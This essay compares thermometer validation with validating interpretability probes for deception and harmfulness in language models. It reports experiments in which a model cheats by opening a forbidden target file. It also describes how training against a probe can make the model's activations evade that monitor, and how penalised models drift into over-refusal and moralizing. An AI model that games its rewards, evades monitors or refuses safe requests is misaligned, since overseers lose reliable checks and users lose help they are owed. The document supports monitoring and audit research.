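Scientists once had to validate thermometers without knowing the true temperature. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, points out that inferring temperature from the height of a mercury column requires knowing how mercury expands as it gets hotter, and that finding this out seems to require a thermometer. Thermometers filled with different liquids agreed in melting ice and boiling water but disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer showed 50°C, one filled with alcohol showed 44°C and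 one filled with water showed 26°C.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to settle the question by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating the temperature of the mixture. Mercury came closest to his calculations. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees, mercury showed 38.6 and alcohol showed 33.7. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton later disputed this, and checking it would again have required a trusted thermometer.

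Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed much less theory. If a type of thermometer is accurate, two instruments of that type must give the same reading in the same place. He called this comparability. Mercury thermometers failed the test at high temperatures because the type of glass affected the reading:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
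| 100°C | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200°C | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 300°C | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350°C | 360.50 | 354.00 |

Air thermometers filled at different densities agreed to within about 0.3°C up to 340°C, so Regnault chose air, although his results didn't prove that air expands evenly with temperature. Chang notes that several types of thermometer might each have been self-consistent while disagreeing with one another, or that no type might have been self-consistent. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, there was no final proof, and scientists had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on.

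They also used imperfect instruments to improve better ones. Regnault's air thermometer contained thin tubes of air whose temperature he measured with mercury thermometers, which he had just found inadequate. This was acceptable because the tubes held so little air that an error in their temperature hardly affected the result, and because mercury thermometers agreed well with air thermometers at moderate temperatures.

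Chang calls such successive correction "epistemic iteration" and illustrates it with a problem Fahrenheit faced. When Fahrenheit mixed two liquids, the temperature of the vessel affected the result. Ideally the vessel would start at the temperature of the mixture, which he didn't yet know. Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, then setting the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating. Each round leaves a smaller error. NYU's notes compare this to a numerical method for solving equations, which can also fail to converge if the first guess is bad.

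Cronbach and Meehl use thermometers to show how a measure can come to be trusted more than the criterion first used to validate it. People initially trusted mercury thermometers because the readings roughly matched their sense of touch. The readings then proved more consistent than touch. For example, they gave nearly the same melting point for different samples of a material. Later, a theory of heat explained why thermometers worked. By then, nobody would have rejected a thermometer because its reading didn't match how warm something felt.

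Measuring temperatures beyond the familiar range was harder. In Siberia in the 1730s, Johann Gmelin recorded a temperature of −120°F. The reading was wrong because his mercury had shrunk when it froze, which happens at about −40°F.

The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. His scale put the melting point of silver at 4,717°F. Other methods, based on melting ice, expanding metal or cooling times, gave values from 1,000°F to 2,233°F. The modern value is about 1,763°F. According to NYU's notes, Chang thinks each rival method had as weak a basis as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. That agreement pointed scientists in the right direction, but the rival methods relied on quite different physical processes.

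### Which of these conditions hold for readouts

Comparability is easy to test. A developer can fit several probes of the same type on different samples of easy cases, labelled by different graders, and compare their verdicts on unlabelled hard cases. Like the mercury thermometers, the probes may agree where there are reference points and diverge beyond them, as Mallen and colleagues' ordinary probes did. If they diverge, the disagreement bound gives the developer a minimum error rate without any labels for the hard cases.

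People can judge many factual claims, and their judgments provide a rough starting point, as touch did for measuring temperature. There is less to start from for deception, because people disagree about how to label even the easy cases.

Regnault's test also assumes that a real property has only one value in a given situation. A clear enough claim is either true or false, but a model may hold contradictory beliefs or represent truth differently in different domains. Two probes could then disagree even though each measures something real, and discarding both would be a mistake.

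Independence is the condition that readouts meet least well. In the 1830s Claude Pouillet checked low temperatures with the expansion of air, the expansion of alcohol and the electric current from a heated junction of two metals, and no single cause was likely to make all three wrong in the same way. Probes, judges and self-reports mostly come from models trained on human writing, often with labels from other such models, so they may share errors. Records of what a model did, formal proofs and outcomes of forecasts are better measures to combine with a readout, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the text.

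Some people doubt that the comparison with physics is useful. *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?*, a forum post about tools for interpreting neural networks, argues that thermometers are valuable because their readings predict things. If one object has a higher reading than another, it will cool when the two touch. Training a network to imitate people's reports of how hot things feel would miss most of this value. A commenter replies that human reports may be the best measure of a psychological attribute, such as how hot something feels. *Sensory Measurements* (Chang and Barwich, 2015) argues that successive correction works for measurements of the senses, such as tests of smell, as well as for physical quantities.

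Which side of the forum discussion is right depends on the target. If a developer wants to know what users would find harmful, a readout that accurately predicts users' opinions is a success. If the target is truth or the model's intention, the readout has to predict something that human opinion does not. For example, a deception probe might predict which claims will later prove inconsistent with the model's action logs, including claims that convinced every judge.

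## Repeating the check once training has begun

A deception probe that correctly predicts a model's action logs has passed a demanding test, but the result applies to the model as it was when tested. Once the probe's score is used as a reward, training changes which outputs the model writes and may also change how it represents deception.

### What a falling flag rate can mean

Suppose a readout flags 20% of a policy's outputs as deceptive before training and 5% afterwards. For simplicity, assume that it never flags an honest output and that it caught every deceptive one at the start. Then

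share flagged = share deceptive × share of deceptive outputs caught,

and several explanations fit the fall from 20% to 5%:

| Explanation | Deceptive outputs | Share of them caught | Deceptive share of unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception fell by three quarters | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Both changed | 10% | 50% | 5.3% |
| The readout now misses three quarters of the deception | 20% | 25% | 15.8% |

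The developer has to label unflagged outputs. Labelling flagged ones doesn't help, because all of them are deceptive in every row. If the readout now misses three quarters of the deception, a random sample of 20 unflagged outputs has about a 97% chance of including a deceptive one. In the middle row, the developer needs a sample of 56 for a 95% chance. These samples are small, but they are useful only if somebody can recognise the deception. Otherwise the developer needs independent evidence, such as logs of what the model did.

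The flag rate could also fall because there are fewer false alarms. Perhaps only 5% of the outputs were ever deceptive, and another 15% were honest but written in a dramatic style that triggered the readout. If training removed that style, the flag rate would fall from 20% to 5% with no change in deception. A developer who had measured the readout's precision before training would at least know how many of the original flags were false alarms.

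### Changed outputs and changed activations

A readout's recall can fall to zero solely because the model's outputs change. Suppose 20 of every 100 outputs are deceptive, and the readout flags 18 of those and nothing else. If training removes every output the readout would flag, 82 remain, and 2 of them are deceptive. Deception has fallen from 20% to 2.4%, but recall has fallen from 90% to zero, even though the readout and the activations for any given text are unchanged. A developer who still assumed 90% recall would see no flags and conclude that almost no deception was left.

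Whether the activations change as well depends partly on how the score enters training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the two effects. Let s(y) be the readout's score for an output y, computed from the policy's own activations. The gradient of the average score is

E[s(y) ∇ log π(y | x)] + E[∇ s(y)].

When training lowers the average score, the first term makes high-scoring outputs less likely. The second term adjusts the activations so that the same output scores lower, which creates a direct incentive to change what the probe reads, whether or not the behaviour changes.

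A developer can drop the second term by treating the score as a fixed number during each update, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy's activations may still drift as a side effect of learning to write different outputs. Computing the score on a frozen copy of the model, as Goodfire's feature-rewards system does, prevents this drift from affecting the reward. The loss of recall in the example could happen with any of these setups.

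### What happened to the original probes

Researchers at Goodfire compared these arrangements in two settings. In the first, they trained Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A file contained the target, and the prompt told the model not to open it. When the researchers rewarded the model only for solving the puzzle in few attempts, it went from opening the file in about 15% of runs to opening it in every run within ten updates. When they subtracted a rule-breaking score, read from the model's internal activations, from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of puzzles honestly.

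This worked whether or not gradients passed through the score. With gradients, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150, while in the other variants it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A new linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint.

In this case, the behaviour really had improved even though the probe had nearly stopped working. The researchers knew this because they could record whether the model opened the file. With only the original probe, they could not have told this outcome apart from one in which the model kept cheating undetected.

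In the second setting, harmfulness, Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusals removed. One method, from earlier work by Libon and colleagues, passes gradients through a probe on the policy's activations. Within 50 updates, it reduced the original probe's AUROC from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64. This happened whether the researchers kept the training probe fixed or refitted it after every update. A newly fitted linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86, so the activations still contained the information.

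When the same probe supplied only a reward, with no gradient through it, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. It was 0.87 in a control run with no harm penalty, so training alone did not damage the probe, and the penalty is the likely cause of the drop. In a further test that supports this, the researchers added a term with gradients through the original probe to a run whose harm penalty acted only through the text. The probe's AUROC was 0.67 instead of 0.82 on Mistral, and 0.74 instead of 0.84 on Llama.

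The gentler method, which computes the reward on a frozen copy of the model, also reduced harm more. A judge model scored the harmfulness of answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, and both models started at about 0.7. The frozen-copy reward brought the score to 0.01, while gradients through the probe brought it to 0.16 on one model and 0.19 on the other. However, the frozen-copy reward also led to more unnecessary refusals, at 14% to 20% of safe requests compared with 2% to 10% for gradients through the probe.

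These results are useful, but most of the harmfulness runs used a single random seed. The researchers calculated the AUROCs by running the same 1,000 labelled answers from an existing dataset through each checkpoint. Because the texts and labels stay fixed, this is a good way to detect changes in the activations, but it can't detect recall lost because the policy's outputs have changed. An AUROC of 0.85 on these old answers therefore doesn't show that the probe would catch the harmful answers the trained policy now writes.

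Longer training made both methods look worse. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, the original probe on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. Activations also grew so large that many tokens passed the cutoff above which training excluded them, and a low training loss no longer meant the policy satisfied the probe.

With the frozen copy, the original probe still reached about 0.85 after 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, and the harm score stayed at 0.01. But the answers to harmful requests had turned into long moralizing speeches or strings of refusal phrases, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of safe requests. A developer who checked only the readout and the harm score would have missed both problems.

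### Five levels of monitoring

"The concept is still detectable after training" can mean several things. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels, according to how much of the original probe a developer may replace. Each level has its own label needs:

| Level | What the developer may change | Labels needed to fit it | Labels needed to score it on new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reuse | Nothing | None beyond the original ones | A random sample of new outputs |
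| 2. Linear refit | The probe's weights | Labelled texts, run through the trained model | A sample that played no part in the fitting |
| 3. Nonlinear refit | Also the type of probe | The same, and usually more of them | The same |
| 4. Different layer | Also the layer | The same, plus some for choosing the layer | A sample that played no part in either choice |
| 5. Different model | Also the model that does the reading | Labels for the outside model, or none if it is a judge that works from a prompt | A random sample of new outputs |

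Levels 3 and 4 are separate from level 2 because a failure at level 2 doesn't show that a model has lost a concept, as an experiment with an image classifier demonstrates. The researchers removed linear information about a picture's background at one layer while the model kept training. At that layer, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe 0.59. Those scores alone would suggest that the information was nearly gone, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers.

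A better score at level 3 doesn't prove there is hidden information either. On harmfulness, nonlinear probes beat refitted linear ones by 0.02 to 0.04, but the margin was similar in the control run.

Level 5 differs in kind from the other levels because the outside model sees only text. It may judge harmful answers well, but it can't establish that the trained model still represents harmfulness in a way that can be read from its activations. It also can't detect a lie that leaves no trace in the text.

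The refits in these experiments needed no new labels because the researchers reused old texts and their labels. This is reasonable for harmfulness, since an answer that explains how to hurt someone is equally harmful whichever model reads it. It works less well for deception, because the label on a lie in an old transcript depends on what the earlier model believed when it wrote the text. The trained model is only reading that transcript, and its own beliefs may have changed. A probe refitted on its activations might learn to recognise other speakers' lies but miss the model's own.

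A developer who wants to refit the probe on the trained model's own outputs needs labels for them, so the argument becomes circular again. If cost is the only obstacle, labeling a sample is still enough, but the developer must buy a new sample of labels for every audit. If no grader can judge the hard cases, the developer can refit only on easy ones and must assume again, this time for the trained model, that the probe extrapolates to the hard ones. The refitted probe's AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 shows that someone with harmfulness labels could still read harmfulness from the trained model's activations.

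The developer can check for some warning signs without labels by scoring new outputs with both the original probe and one refitted on old texts. Frequent disagreement shows that at least one probe has become unreliable, but the probes may agree only because both miss the same new kind of deception.

The angle between the old and new probe directions is a poor substitute for this comparison. In one Mistral run with the frozen copy, the direction that separates the average harmful answer from the average safe one turned by about 50 degrees, but the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84.

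### The dispute over training on readouts

Some critics think developers should not train on interpretability signals at all. They argue mainly that a readout is most valuable as a test set. A good score on the finished model is evidence about the model if training never used the readout, but once training has rewarded that score, the model may simply have learned to produce it. Fel and colleagues cite Zvi Mowshowitz's 2025 essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* as an example of this view. When a model learns to produce the score in this way, they call it "circumvention" rather than the more common "obfuscation", because "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal. The earlier work they cite on this problem includes *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026), which concerns deception probes in reinforcement learning.

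Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* concedes that naive training against a probe teaches the model to fool the probe. But it argues that the outcome depends on the details of the method, and gives the frozen copy as an example of a design that has worked so far. It also proposes training with tools that need little compute, because they have to run constantly, and using more compute-heavy tools, such as activation oracles, only for testing.

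This proposal depends on how independent the two sets of tools are. Goodfire acknowledges that all such tools may rely on shared assumptions about how models represent concepts. In the harmfulness runs, training used a probe at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, so a probe reserved for testing at layer 12 or 25 would have lost accuracy too. Activation oracles may not solve this problem. Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles trained on a secret-keeping model often failed to name the secret.

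Defenders can reply that the test set was never fully held out from training. All reinforcement learning rewards some imperfect measure of what developers want, and models also learn to exploit measures of visible behaviour. Fel and colleagues point out that developers already put indirect pressure on their monitors when they see a model cheat and adjust the rewards until they no longer see it cheat. This is a fair point about current practice, and also a reason to protect the remaining independent checks more carefully.

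They also argue that researchers can list and detect the forms circumvention takes. A concept may move to a new direction, which refitting a linear probe finds, or take a nonlinear form, which a nonlinear probe finds. They don't claim that the list is complete, and in some of their image experiments the nonlinear probe failed too. The larger problem for hard cases is that detecting any of these forms means fitting a new probe, which requires labels, and the researchers had labels for everything they tested.

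A developer can also train the model on an outside judge of its text instead of a reward read from its activations. In the harmfulness experiments, the original probe still worked almost as well after training with two such methods, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.87. However, these methods reduced Mistral's harm score only to 0.25 and 0.27, compared with 0.01 for the internal reward. The researchers tried many settings for the internal reward but describe only one configuration for each text-based method, so tuning may explain part of the gap. A developer should try an outside judge first when the text reveals the target, but there may be no such judge for a target like intention.

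The practical disagreement is fairly narrow. The host of The Cognitive Revolution introduces *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, by saying that both accept their techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models today. They argue that AI is advancing too fast to leave any route to control unexplored. Critics can accept the research and still worry that a technique that improves performance will be hard to keep out of commercial training.

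The evidence so far is strong enough to justify a rule against passing gradients through a readout that anyone will later need to trust. The evidence for the frozen copy is encouraging but weaker, because it comes mostly from one company with a commercial interest in the method, and from models far smaller than frontier models. In Prasad and colleagues' hallucination experiment, the policy had also barely moved from its starting point. None of these experiments trained a model against a readout of strategic deception, where labels are hardest to get and the incentive to trust the readout is greatest.

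### A schedule for audits

A developer who goes ahead can plan the checks before the first update:

1. Reserve labelled texts, grader time and money.
2. Keep some readouts and some behavioural tests out of the reward.
3. Audit fresh outputs at fixed intervals, with a control run for comparison.
4. Write down in advance which results will stop training.

**Reserving labels.** The developer has to reserve a set of labelled texts, and also the capacity to label new outputs during the run, since nobody can label those in advance. Running the labelled texts through each checkpoint takes almost no extra work and reveals changes in the activations. If the plan includes planted secrets or other tests with known answers, some should stay unused until the end.

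**Keeping readouts out of the reward.** A reserved readout should differ from the rewarded one in more than its layer or random seed, or the two are likely to share errors. If the behaviour leaves an action log, the log is a better check still. The developer must also avoid using the reserved checks to choose settings or checkpoints. Using a reserved probe to choose the best of 50 runs amounts to training against it slowly. In their behavioural tests, Fel and colleagues selected checkpoints using one set of harmful requests and kept a second set out of selection. On the second set, the frozen-copy reward scored 0.01 on Mistral and 0.03 on Llama, so the improvement wasn't confined to the requests used for selection.

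Refitting the rewarded probe every few updates to keep it valid can make matters worse. In one experiment on a small artificial network, a concept's current direction was repeatedly located and removed. When this was done at intervals of 20 steps or more, the concept came back in a form that a linear probe could read. At intervals of 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe found almost nothing, but a nonlinear one recovered the concept almost perfectly. This was a toy model with a different kind of intervention, so the numbers won't carry over. Still, a developer who refits the rewarded probe should treat it as a new readout and validate it again.

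Each audit should check the readout and the behaviour separately. To check the readout, the developer labels random samples of flagged and unflagged outputs from the current policy. To check the behaviour, someone has to read the outputs and measure things the reward doesn't, such as length and refusals of safe requests. Reading a few of the moralizing speeches would have been enough to notice the problem.

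The right interval between checks depends on how fast things can go wrong. Fel and colleagues evaluated their arithmetic runs every tenth update, yet cheating rose from 15% to 100% within ten updates under the ordinary reward. In one of the Llama runs, the policy refused almost every safe request between updates 15 and 30 and then recovered, so a developer who checked only at update 50 would have missed the problem. It makes sense to check more often at the start and whenever the outputs are changing quickly.

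**Fixing a stopping rule.** Suppose that before training, 1% of unflagged outputs are deceptive. The developer plans 15 audits and labels 60 random unflagged outputs at each. One deceptive output in 60 would be unremarkable, so the rule has to allow for chance:

| Stop if an audit finds at least | Chance of stopping at some point although nothing has changed |
|---|---|
| 3 deceptive outputs | 29% |
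| 4 deceptive outputs | 5% |

With the threshold at four, a readout that had begun to miss three quarters of the deception, as in the first example, would fail its next audit about 99% of the time. Smaller failures are harder to catch. If the deceptive share of unflagged outputs rose from 1% to 5%, each audit would have only a 35% chance of stopping the run, though the chance that at least one of five audits would stop it is 89%. The plan takes 900 labels for the unflagged outputs. The last audit should use a larger sample, because no later audit can catch a failure it misses.

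The rule should also say what happens after a stop. The sensible response is to return to the last checkpoint that passed, find out what went wrong, and change the reward before trying again. The rule should limit the number of attempts too. If each bad policy has a 5% chance of passing the final audit, a developer who trains and audits 20 of them has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass.
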